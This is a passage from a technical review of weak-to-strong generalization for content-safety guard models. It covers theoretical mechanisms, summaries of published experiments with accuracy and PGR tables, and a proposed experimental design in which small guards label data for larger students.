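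They prove a more general version, in which the student's functions form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two functions in the set is also in it. If the set contains the truth, the gain is at least the misfit. The proof uses the triangle formed by the teacher, the student and the truth. The student is the point in the set closest to the teacher, so the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a small step from the student toward the truth would lead to a point closer to the teacher, and that point would still be in the set because the set is convex. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

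The result is attractive because an experimenter can measure misfit without gold labels. But it requires that the student can express the truth, at least approximately. If the functions the student can express only come within a squared distance ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens by a term of order √ε. In the third row of the table, the misfit is three times the gain, and in the fourth, the student disagrees with its teacher but gains nothing.

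In ordinary compression, the misfit between student and teacher can consist entirely of the student's mistakes. This happens when the teacher makes no errors and the student is too simple to reproduce its labels. A small guard's disagreements with its teacher therefore show nothing about a gain until someone checks them against gold labels.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, object that misfit results do not establish weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense, because those results require a student that cannot fit the teacher's function. Such a student may have a different bias rather than greater strength. Charikar and colleagues partly concede the point. In their experiments with few samples, the less expressive model learned the better representation, and they argue that this model should count as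 the strong one.

The formula is also limited for guards because it describes squared error in the scores, while guard papers report F1 or accuracy at a threshold. Filtering can improve a guard's probabilities without changing any of its verdicts.

### Equally accurate teachers can be worth different amounts

Teachers A and B are equally accurate, but A's labels produce a much better student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this point into a theory of how to choose teachers. If a teacher's squared error is R and the error the student cannot avoid is ‖f_out‖², the gain can be anywhere from −‖f_out‖² to R − ‖f_out‖². With R = 5 and ‖f_out‖² = 1, as in the lower half of the table, the student's error could be anywhere from 1 higher than its teacher's to 4 lower, so the teacher's accuracy alone does not determine whether the gain is positive or negative.

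Unlabeled text doesn't settle the question either. The paper constructs two possible truths consistent with the same two teachers, the same student and the same unlabeled data. Training on the first teacher's labels yields a gain of −1 under one truth and 3 under the other, and the second teacher's gains are the reverse. Under both truths, a student trained on gold labels would beat both teachers. An experimenter without gold labels could train any number of students and still not know which teacher to use.

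With unlimited unlabeled text, choosing among four teachers requires estimating at most three numbers from gold labels, however many parameters the student has. This suggests training a trial student on each teacher's labels and comparing the students on a gold-labeled set. Cruz Filho and colleagues instead chose the teacher that itself scored best, a natural choice that may not have produced the best students.

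The same reasoning applies to averaging several teachers' labels. A teacher may have a large error, almost none of which the student can express. Weights chosen to make the averaged labels as accurate as possible give this teacher almost no influence, but it should have a large weight because the student would filter out most of its error.

These results hold for squared error and for students whose output is linear in the labels, such as those that train only the last layer with a fixed regularization penalty or stopping time. Fine-tuning the whole network breaks this linearity, so for most guards the theory justifies running the comparison but can't predict its outcome.

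### Training that stops short of copying the teacher

A student that could reproduce its teacher perfectly can still outperform it if training stops before the student matches the teacher. Medvedev and colleagues show this in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and never trained. The teacher has few random units and fits the gold labels as well as those units allow. The student has far more units and trains on the teacher's outputs by gradient descent.

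Gradient descent first learns the patterns along which the data vary most. In this model the truth consists of such patterns, while some of the teacher's error lies in patterns with less variation. If training stops at the right moment, the student has learned the truth and little of that error. If training continues until it converges, the student imitates the teacher and the gain disappears.

The paper also proves how large the gain can be. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a student in a linear network can reach roughly the square of its teacher's error. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a teacher with an error of 0.5 could only produce a student with an error of 0.25. No random-feature student can improve on this if its teacher fits the gold labels optimally. Early stopping can therefore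 reduce the error by a larger factor when the teacher is already good.

The student in these networks is larger than its teacher, but it isn't pretrained and has no prior knowledge of the task. Two papers from 2026 also remove the size difference.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze linear regression in which teacher and student are each trained on every example once. The student inherits all of the teacher's error along the directions it has already learned and a damped version of it along the others. Longer training reduces the damped error but adds to the inherited error, so there is a best stopping point. They prove that the student can beat its teacher even when the two have the same architecture, assuming that both models can express the true function and that this function involves only a few leading directions.

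Their analysis also shows that filtering cannot recover a part of the truth that the teacher cannot detect. A student trained on the teacher's labels lacks that part too, even if the student has unlimited data and could have represented it.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) also use neither early stopping nor regularization. In their main model, teacher and student are linear models of the same kind, trained by the same rule until they fit their labels exactly. Only the number of teacher-labeled examples limits the student. If the models have 1,000 parameters, a student with 1,000 or more examples reproduces the teacher exactly. With fewer examples, it keeps only part of what the teacher learned.

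The student tends to retain more of what it learns from the teacher along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and to lose more along the others. If the truth stands out from the teacher's errors in those high-variance directions, the student loses more of the error than of the truth. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, it loses both in the same proportion and there is no gain. The number of examples also matters, since the student may learn too little of the truth from too few and learns the teacher's errors from too many.

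The paper then gives the student more random features than the teacher. How much of the teacher's error passes to the student depends on whichever is scarcer, the student's features or its examples. When features are scarcer, the student beats the teacher only if it is wide enough. A gain that appears only in larger students can therefore arise without pretraining, so it is not proof of elicitation.

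Regularization works in a similar way. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, and the best penalty is the noise variance times the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. With 500 parameters, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, it is 0.25. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a ridge student cannot beat a ridge teacher whose penalty is at or above this value. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student can beat it by using a suitable penalty of its own. When the student has more parameters than examples, its penalty must be in a middle range, and sometimes no penalty works.

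That last condition seems to conflict with the gains Zeinalpour and Najafi obtain without any penalty. The results differ because Moniri and Hassani assume inputs that vary equally in every direction, the case where lost information cannot help.

For guards, this suggests controlling for how well the teacher was trained. An experimenter who trains the teacher can tune its penalty and stopping point as carefully as the student's, then check whether the student still outperforms the teacher. If not, the student's earlier gain only made up for the teacher's poor training. With a ready-made teacher, the experimenter can instead train a student from the same pretrained model the teacher started from. This student has no extra knowledge from pretraining, so its gain estimates how much the second round of training contributes by itself.

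### Knowledge the student brings from pretraining

Moniri and Hassani describe two further mechanisms that do require the student to have more knowledge than the teacher. In one, pretraining gives the student a direction close to the true one, and the penalty is lighter along that direction. If the two directions are close enough, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. The gain depends on how well the pretrained features suit the task, not on how many parameters the student has.

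In the other, the truth is the sum of an easy component and a hard one. The teacher can learn only the easy component from its gold labels. The student already knows the hard one from pretraining and learns the easy one from the teacher's labels. A guard might work this way if the teacher supplied the specific rules of a policy, while the student already understood role-play and other disguises that the teacher cannot recognize. The proof covers a single training step and assumes that the student has the hard component from the start. The authors warn that excessive training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard component.

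Two papers from May 2026 study elicitation in more detail. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a task in which the label depends on one direction in the input. This dependence is so complicated that a student starting from random weights learns essentially nothing, even from gold labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of input dimensions. The paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabeled data vary most, as a stand-in for pretraining.

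The proof rests on four main conditions:

- The dominant direction in the unlabeled data stands out clearly enough to find.
- That direction is close to the one the task depends on.
- The weak supervisor's labels are informative, and their bias is small enough.
- The training steps are small enough.

The student then starts close enough to the truth that the correct part of the labels influences it more than the supervisor's bias does. Its error falls, then levels off at a value that depends on that bias. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts very close to the correct direction. For three example networks, the limit was between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, although simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

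The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth, so it guarantees a gain only if the supervisor's distance exceeds the bound. In long simulated runs, the student's error gradually rose back toward the supervisor's. Early-stopping theories predict the same pattern, so a gain that peaks and then declines during training is compatible with both filtering and elicitation.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start the student with less information. They study a reward model whose score is a sum over several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. For each task, pretraining gives the student a small group of dimensions that contains the direction, but not the direction itself. The weak model has learned only one task. The student generates inputs mostly within that task's dimensions, has the weak model score them, and trains on a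 transformed version of the scores.

They prove that the number of examples the student uses to find the direction depends on the size of the small group, not on the total number of input dimensions. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a group of 128, the student came close to the correct direction within 10,000 steps. A comparison student with correct labels had not done so after 20 million steps. But its inputs came from all 1,024 dimensions, so much of the difference is probably due to the choice of inputs rather than the source of the labels.

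The student's gain here differs from what PGR usually measures. On the specialist's own task, the student's guaranteed accuracy is no higher than the specialist's. The student surpasses the specialist by keeping its pretrained features for the other tasks, which the specialist never learned. A guard trained on a hate-speech specialist's verdicts might similarly learn that category and retain what it knew about fraud. It would then outperform the specialist on a test covering both categories, but might not on hate speech alone.

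The analysis covers only the student's internal features, so it does not establish that the final scores for the other tasks stay accurate, and all the experiments use synthetic data. Both papers' conclusions also depend heavily on the assumption that pretraining has already produced something close to what the task needs. How far that holds for a particular content policy has to be tested. Pretraining probably teaches a model a good deal about violence in general, but it may teach nothing about a company's rule on advertising knives.

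### A grid of teacher and student sizes

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested every pairing of four model sizes as teacher and student. They pretrained language models, so the results concern next-word prediction, not safety labels. Every model trained on 50 billion tokens. The student's loss combined the true next word with the teacher's probabilities, and they compared this student with the same one trained on the true text alone.

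Each cell gives three percentage improvements. The first is in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the kind of text the models trained on. The second is the average improvement in perplexity on 11 other collections of text, and the third is the average improvement in accuracy on 15 benchmarks. Positive numbers are better for all three.

| Student | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
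|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B | 0.1 / 0.5 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 3.2 / 2.1 | 2.6 / 5.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 5.3 / 1.9 |
| 1.7B | −0.3 / 1.6 / 0.7 | 1.0 / 3.5 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 6.1 / 3.4 | 3.9 / 7.3 / 3.2 |
| 3.8B | −1.8 / 0.3 / 0.3 | −0.3 / 2.7 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 4.7 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 6.2 / 3.0 |
| 8B | −3.2 / 1.4 / −0.3 | −1.9 / 3.4 / 0.6 | −0.6 / 4.8 / 1.8 | 0.8 / 7.1 / 3.1 |

On familiar text, a smaller teacher made the student's predictions worse in all six pairings. The effect was largest for the 8-billion-parameter student, whose predictions worsened by 3.2%, 1.9% and 0.6% with teachers of 0.7, 1.7 and 3.8 billion parameters. On unfamiliar text, the same three teachers improved its predictions by 1.4%, 3.4% and 4.8%. Guard experiments on the same student could therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether they tested only familiar or only unfamiliar text.

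Teachers the same size as the student helped on all three measures at every size. In these pairings, teacher and student differed only in random seed, so some benefit is possible without a difference in strength. But training always included the true text, and the teacher's labels may help only in combination with it.

The grid does not measure weak-to-strong gains, because it compares each distilled student with the same student trained without distillation, rather than with its teacher. The 8-billion-parameter student had a perplexity of 9.0 without distillation. Distillation from its smallest teacher made this 3.2% worse, or about 9.3, which is still far better than the teacher's own 14.9. The student beats the teacher easily because it learned from real text, and the teacher's labels made it slightly worse at predicting familiar text.

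Lu and Liu also tried six weights on the teacher's probabilities and reported the best one for each measure, which favors distillation a little. When the teacher was smaller than the student, the best weight was nearly always 0.2, the lowest they tried, so the smallest improvements in the table are weak evidence.

### Varying the student's knowledge while the labels stay fixed

A deeper problem with using a grid of sizes to test elicitation is that larger models usually know more but also have more features. In random-feature networks, extra features can produce a gain without any knowledge. A better test keeps the architecture fixed and varies only how much the student learned in pretraining.

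Yao and colleagues did this with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in its pretraining. As students, they used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. The weak supervisors were models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The task was reward modeling on preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. At each checkpoint, they froze the student and trained a single linear layer on the weak labels.

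Students from early checkpoints, such as the first 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, did not beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did, and their accuracy rose before leveling off with some fluctuation. The models' size and the source of the labels stayed the same, so the trend must come from pretraining, which is good evidence that a student's prior knowledge matters.

The student's improvement during pretraining is weaker evidence that weak labels elicit knowledge in the sense Burns and colleagues proposed. A frozen network with a trained linear layer is almost exactly the student in the filtering formula. Early in pretraining, its features express little of the truth, so f_out is large and the student is less accurate than its supervisor. As pretraining continues, f_out shrinks and the student improves even if it copies just as many of the supervisor's errors. Consistent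 with this, the student's accuracy tracked how well a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its features, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data.

A student's ceiling, its score when trained on gold labels, helps separate the two accounts, because a student that expresses more of the truth should have a higher ceiling. The most informative comparison is therefore between checkpoints that differ in amount of pretraining but have nearly equal ceilings. Such checkpoints may not be hard to find, since English guards of very different sizes have similar ceilings. It also helps to include a student that starts from the same pretrained model as the teacher. The table shows what each mechanism predicts.

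| Source of the gain | Student starts from the teacher's pretrained model | Student has more pretraining but the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the student cannot express | No gain | No consistent trend |
| Early stopping, regularization or few labels | Gain possible | Little change, unless the features suit the task better |
| Elicited knowledge | No gain | Gain grows |

The exception in the second row matters because prior knowledge may work partly through filtering. In the analysis by Wu and colleagues, early stopping removes more of the teacher's error when the student's features concentrate the task in fewer directions, and pretraining can produce such features. The experiment can therefore show whether the gain depends on prior knowledge, but not how that knowledge produces it.

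All the students should train on the same texts with the same teacher labels, and the experiment should also measure the share of the teacher's errors that each student copies. If more pretraining only helps the student express the truth, most of the improvement should come on texts the teacher already gets right. If it lets the student overrule the teacher, the share of copied errors should fall. Across checkpoints with equal ceilings, the gain should stay roughly level if it needs no prior knowledge. If it comes from elicitation, it should grow with the knowledge the student had before training on the labels.

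## Reversing the pipeline so that a small guard labels for a larger model

The direct test reverses the ordinary guard pipeline, so that a small guard labels the moderation data and a larger model trains on those labels. This requires little more than normal distillation, but few researchers have tried it on harm judgments, and they mostly left out the controls needed to explain a gain.

### The five runs

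A full experiment compares five scores on the same gold-labeled test.

| Run | Training labels | What the score is for |
|---|---|---|
| Small labeler | Gold | Sets the bottom of the PGR scale |
| Large student | The labeler's | Shows whether there is a gain at all |
| Large student | Gold | Sets the ceiling, and reveals a gap too narrow to measure |
| Large student, prompted with the policy | None | Rules out ability the student had before it saw any labels |
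| Student of the labeler's size | The labeler's | Rules out filtering, early stopping and other gains that need no extra strength |

The first three are the 2023 design. The fourth matters because a large model that has read the policy may already judge texts better than the small guard does. If so, it would beat the guard after almost any training that did no harm, so only the improvement over the prompted score should be credited to the labels. The prompted model's threshold needs to be set so that its false-alarm rate matches that of the others.

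The student in the fifth run should start from the labeler's own pretrained model. If it gains as much as the large student, the large student's greater strength did not matter. A copy of the finished labeler would already produce the labeler's probabilities, so training on them as soft labels would hardly change it.

Suppose the labeler scores 0.80, the large student 0.86 and the ceiling 0.90. PGR is 0.6, but two controls qualify that result. If the prompted model scores 0.83, the labels added only three points to what the student could already do. If a student the same size as the labeler scores 0.82, two of the six points gained over the labeler did not require a stronger student. The two controls measure different things, so their results should not be added together.

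The labeler must not label texts it trained on, because its labels for those texts are unusually accurate. When the research group EleutherAI replicated the 2023 experiment, it avoided this by splitting the texts into four sets. It trained the labeler on the first set, which had gold labels. The labeler then labeled the second set, used to train the student, and the third, used to decide when to stop training. EleutherAI tested all the models on the fourth set, which also had gold labels.

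Choosing a labeler by size alone can ruin the experiment. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters, trained on 54.1 million samples, that matches or beats models nearly seven times its size on text safety benchmarks. A larger student trained on a modest gold set might have a ceiling below that guard's score. It is safer to fine-tune a small general model on limited gold data and measure the gap before training any students.

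### Safe and unsafe prompts labeled by GPT-2

*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) comes closest to the reversed guard experiment. GPT-2 small labeled prompts as safe or unsafe, and GPT-2 medium was trained on those labels. The paper describes its safety score as accuracy at identifying unsafe prompts.

| Labels | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
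|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labeler | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Several labelers, combined by voting | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |

The student gains 2.5 points and recovers less than a fifth of the gap. For the second row, Ye and colleagues trained several labelers on random resamples of the data and combined their labels by voting. They describe the improvement as significant, but voting raised the labels' score by 0.006 and the student's by 0.004, so PGR fell slightly. Even the main gain is uncertain, because the paper gives no error bars and each score would have a standard error of about 0.013 if the test set was a tenth of the 11,468 prompts.

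The prompts are a more serious problem. The 6,421 unsafe ones came from AdvBench and S-Eval, two collections built to test models' safety. Those collections contain too few safe prompts, so the team asked ChatGPT for "safe and useful prompts" and collected 5,047. The ten safe prompts printed in the appendix all resemble essay questions, such as one on the role of humor in coping with life's challenges, and three begin with "Discuss". A model could do well by recognizing ChatGPT's style and choice of topics without learning anything about harm.

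PGR cannot reveal this shortcut, because the ceiling model trains on the same two kinds of prompt and the test contains them too. A student that gets better at detecting a prompt's source therefore appears to get better at detecting harm. The models seem not to have used the shortcut fully, since their scores are modest. The scores may also be modest because of how the team measured safety, since the paper's examples show models writing replies or refusals rather than verdicts.

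In a new experiment, researchers could check for the problem by training a simple word-count classifier on the same prompts. If it nearly matches the ceiling, the test provides little evidence about harm. The better remedy is to take safe and unsafe prompts from the same source, such as real chatbot traffic, or to pair each unsafe prompt with a harmless one in similar words.

Ye and colleagues also tested toxicity, using GPT-1 and GPT-2 models that continue a piece of text. An automatic scorer gave the labeler's continuations an average toxicity of 0.259, the student's 0.222 and the ceiling model's 0.200. By the paper's own formula,

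PGR = (0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.63

The paper's figure of 0.373 is the share of the gap that the student did not recover. The corrected figure, 0.627, is much more favorable, but the experiment tests the student's writing rather than its ability to judge harm. Some of the continuations printed in the paper are also gibberish, which can score low on toxicity while being useless.

The paper doesn't report results for a prompted student or for a student the same size as the labeler. GPT-2 medium would probably have understood little of a written policy. The small gain it showed could therefore come from filtering, a better ability to recognize ChatGPT's style, or chance.

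### Choosing the less harmful of two replies

More of the evidence comes from reward models trained to pick the less harmful of two replies. Unlike response moderation, this task doesn't require a threshold or a decision about whether either reply is acceptable. In the 2023 experiment, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap on reward modeling.

In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They divided a harmlessness dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples, one for training on gold labels, one for the labeler to label and one for testing. A given student did better with a more capable labeler.

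The task left little room for a gain, however. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, already chose the right reply in 92.45% of cases, and the smallest GPT-2 model did so in 90.95%. The preferred replies therefore probably share surface features that are easy to learn. With more passes through the weak labels, the larger students' accuracy fell toward the labeler's, and GPT-2 XL ended up below the smallest GPT-2 model, which had labeled its data.

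The paper also measures calibration, which matters to anyone who sets a guard's threshold. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.80 are harmful. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.049 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.042 for the smallest GPT-2 model, and larger models tended to have larger errors. Longer training on the weak labels reduced both the students' calibration error and their accuracy, because the students became more like their labeler in both respects.

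Yao and colleagues prove that the student's calibration error cannot be far from the labeler's if their outputs are similar. On a yes-or-no task, the two errors differ by at most

√(1 − exp(−D))

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities. The guarantee is loose in practice. A small divergence of 0.01 still allows a difference of 0.10, which is more than twice the whole calibration error of either small labeler. An experimenter has to measure the student's calibration on gold labels and reset its threshold after training.

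The most recent results on harmlessness use larger models. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) paired a 1-billion-parameter Llama labeler with an 8-billion-parameter student, and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 labeler with another 8-billion-parameter student. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of students trained with the ordinary loss, averaged over three training runs. The models were trained and tested on the same dataset.

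| Dataset | Models | Labeler | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | Llama | 70.02 | 73.11 | 72.54 | 1.23 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 85.92 | 90.83 | 89.28 | 1.46 |
| RAIL | Llama | 89.21 | 90.24 | 91.06 | 0.56 |
| Anthropic Harmless | Qwen3 | 71.80 | 73.28 | 72.72 | 1.61 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Qwen3 | 87.97 | 88.79 | 88.05 | 10.25 |
| RAIL | Qwen3 | 89.31 | 88.80 | 91.98 | −0.19 |

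Five of the six students scored higher than their labeler, but four of them also scored higher than the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) of 10.25 comes from dividing a gain of 0.82 points by a gap of 0.08 points between the labeler and the ceiling, while scores varied by as much as 0.77 points between runs.

The ceiling is too low on PKU-SafeRLHF. The 1-billion-parameter Llama labeler trained on Anthropic Harmless scores 90.75% there, more than the 8-billion-parameter model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own gold labels. One possible reason is that individual preference labels are noisy and the labeler's probabilities are a smoother training target. The same-size control would test this, since a 1-billion-parameter student should benefit from smoother labels too. Le and colleagues report neither that run nor a prompted student, so their results don't show that the gains come from the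 larger model's strength.

The paper also tests each model on datasets it did not train on. The students' lead over their labelers carried over well on harmlessness, despite the paper's title, averaging 1.8 points on the dataset they trained on and 1.7 on the others. Their accuracy often fell on the new datasets, though. The Llama student trained on its labeler's PKU-SafeRLHF labels scored 64.23% on Anthropic Harmless, and training on gold labels instead raised that only to 64.88%, so most of the loss came from the change of dataset rather than from the quality of the labels.

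Le and colleagues then added a penalty for moving the student's internal features away from those of the pretrained model. This improved on ordinary training in five of the six familiar-dataset tests, by at most 1.4 points, and tied in the other. The result fits the idea that pretrained knowledge helps a student resist its labeler's errors, but the paper does not measure how many errors the students copied. The confidence loss from the 2023 experiment helped in three of the six tests and hurt in the other three.

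A higher average can hide a new kind of mistake, in which the labeler is unsure and the student is confidently wrong. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) counted errors where the student's confidence in the better reply was below 0.25 and the labeler's was between 0.25 and 0.75. Across four training methods and two datasets, these made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the students' errors.

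The paper calls these errors "deception", although the measurement doesn't imply an intention to deceive. It reports a correlation of 0.93 between the frequency of these errors and the spread of the student's confidence, and proposes the spread as a warning sign. Part of that correlation follows from the definition, because a student whose confidence stays near 0.5 cannot be confidently wrong. The rest is tentative because there are only eight combinations, as Osooli and colleagues acknowledge. Guard developers could still use the measure to choose which texts people should check first, namely those where the labeler was unsure and the student is confident.

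### Results with untrained and same-size students

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) include both missing controls in *Trust Functions*, a paper on other tasks. They trained students of up to 14 billion parameters on labels from the smallest model in each family. The table gives the students' average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks after training on randomly chosen weak labels. The OLMo2 labeler scored 43.1% and the Qwen3 labeler 52.6%.

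| Student | Before training | Weak labels | Gold labels | Lead over labeler | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (same size) | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 26.2 | 4.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 31.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (same size) | 52.6 | 59.2 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 25.9 | 6.5 |
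| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 85.2 | 31.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 33.4 | 6.6 |

The largest Qwen3 student beats its labeler by 33.4 points and has a PGR of 0.97. But its PGR was already 0.78 before any training on the labels, and the labels improved it by exactly as much as they improved a student the same size as the labeler. Without these two comparisons, the first two figures would look like powerful weak-to-strong generalization. Among the OLMo2 models, the largest student gained the least.

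The same-size gains also need some caution because the labelers, unlike those in the 2023 design, had no training on the task, so the small students may mainly have learned the question format. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the inflated PGR by measuring progress from the untrained student instead of from the labeler. By their measure, the OLMo2-13B student recovers 12% of the available improvement, while its PGR is 0.83.

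Their chess experiment shows what a real effect of strength could look like. Untrained models solved none of the puzzles in the required format. In the Qwen3 family, the labeler solved 6.9%, a student of the same size 10.6%, and the 14-billion-parameter student 38.1%. Strength clearly mattered here, although the larger model may simply have been better at learning chess from imperfect labels. In the OLMo2 family, the labeler solved 28.5%, the same-size student 34.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter student 38.3%, so the same-size student achieved nearly two thirds of the largest student's gain over the labeler.

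EleutherAI's replication includes a related control, in which a model with half a billion parameters labeled data for a larger student, Llama 3 8B. The student beat the labeler on 21 of 25 datasets, and on the other four all the models scored almost perfectly. Three of those four came from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments, so the tasks nearest to content moderation were too easy to show a difference between the models.

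The team then had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy of Llama 3 8B on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement, so retraining at the same size does not always produce a gain. But the first student may already have removed the easy errors, so this result does not replace a same-size run on the original labels.

### Whether different mistakes predict the gain

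A student might also improve because its labeler has knowledge that the student lacks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired each of four labelers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students of 7 to 9 billion, and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiment.

They measured how similarly two models behave after allowing for their accuracy. If A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from two models whose errors are unrelated, then

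similarity = (A − E) / (1 − E)

If one guard is right on 80% of texts and another on 75%, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 60% and both wrong on 5%, so their expected agreement, E, is 0.65. If two guards with these accuracies actually agree on 86% of texts, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.6. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their final verdicts.

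Students improved more from training when they were initially less similar to the labeler, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because a student that starts out bad at a task both disagrees with a good labeler and has a lot to learn. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still statistically significant. Similarity is therefore worth measuring before an expensive training run, but it predicts improvement only roughly.

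On average, the students scored 75.1% before training, their labelers 79.2%, the students trained on those labels 82.5%, and the students trained on gold labels 86.3%, which gives a PGR of about 0.46. Here the students started below their labelers, so their ability before training cannot explain why they finished ahead.

Goel and colleagues then grouped the test examples by which models classified them correctly. When the labeler was wrong and the student trained on gold labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it copied about 28% of those errors. They attribute these corrections to elicitation. The same-size run would be useful here too, because filtering could produce some of the corrections.

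The student trained on weak labels was right on 42.2% of the examples that the labeler got right and the gold-trained student got wrong. The paper says that only knowledge passed on by the labeler can explain this. But training the same model twice on the same gold labels also produces somewhat different mistakes. Training a second student on gold labels would show how much of the 42.2% is due to chance differences between runs.

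A small guard and the larger model it labels for may make the same mistakes. Many guards are trained on the same public datasets, and Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 language models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. A labeler trained on separate human judgments might therefore teach a large student more than an equally accurate guard trained on those datasets.

### Keeping only the labels that are probably right

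If most of a weak labeler's errors could be found before the student is trained, the student would not have to generalize correctly despite them. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to predict from the labeler's internal activations whether each label is correct. They train this network on one benchmark with gold labels, use it to score the weak labels on other benchmarks, and give the student only the highest-scoring labels.

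On the multiple-choice benchmarks, about 98% of the selected labels were correct. The OLMo2-13B student scored 80.9% when trained on them, compared with 74.7% on randomly chosen labels and 81.2% on gold labels. EleutherAI had less success with a simpler method, which dropped the 10% of labels that most contradicted a classifier trained on the student's features. An important difference is that the trust network learns from gold labels what the labeler's mistakes look like.

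Selecting weak labels also changes which texts the student trains on, which complicates the comparison with the ceiling model. In chess, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 44.1% of the puzzles after training on selected weak labels and 39.9% after training on gold labels for a random set. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced their labels with gold ones, the student solved 43.6%, so most of the advantage over gold training came from the choice of puzzles. The ceiling model for a student trained on selected labels therefore needs to be trained on the same texts with gold labels.

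The selected chess puzzles were easier than average. In moderation, the method might likewise keep obvious cases, such as blatant threats and cake recipes, and discard the borderline cases that a guard most needs to learn. It could also miss a systematic error that doesn't appear in its gold data, such as false alarms on medical questions about overdose.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer a way to choose how many labels to keep. If a share r of n checked labels above a given trust threshold is wrong, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate is at most

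r + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With 500 checked labels, 3% of them wrong, and δ = 0.05, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 8.5%. Trying many thresholds and choosing the best weakens this guarantee unless the calculation accounts for it. A guard developer should also calculate the limit separately for each kind of text, because a low overall error rate can hide a systematic error in one kind.

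### Whether robustness passes through the labels

People who want harmful content try to get past guards, so a larger student needs to withstand attacks as well as score well on ordinary text. Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether properties such as robustness carry over from weak labels in *Generalizing Trust*. The labelers were Pythia models with 14 and 70 million parameters, and the students had 410 million and 1 billion. None of the tasks involved judging harm, but one set used text altered to fool a classifier.

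Special training raised the smallest labeler's accuracy on the altered text from 71% to 78%. A 410-million-parameter student trained normally on its labels became more robust than before but did not overtake the labeler. The student overtook the labeler when it also received the special training, except when the labeler had 70 million parameters. Resistance to leaking private training data did not transfer to the student in any version. A developer who hardens a small guard against jailbreaks should therefore not expect its labels alone to make a larger guard harder to fool, and should test both on attacks.

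### Bringing the test up to date

The models in these experiments are old and small. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has at most 1.5 billion parameters. The Pythia models date from 2023, and the ones used here have at most 1 billion. Le and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter students, which are much closer to current guards, but trained them to compare replies rather than apply a content policy. No published study appears to combine all five runs on moderation labels.

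Such a study is now practical. A 0.6-billion-parameter model could learn a policy from gold labels and then label prompts for students of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The prompts should be multilingual, since Qwen3Guard's scores on multilingual prompts rose by ten points with model size. With three repetitions, the labeler and the same-size student need six training runs, and the two larger students need twelve because each is trained separately on weak and gold labels. The prompted students need no training.

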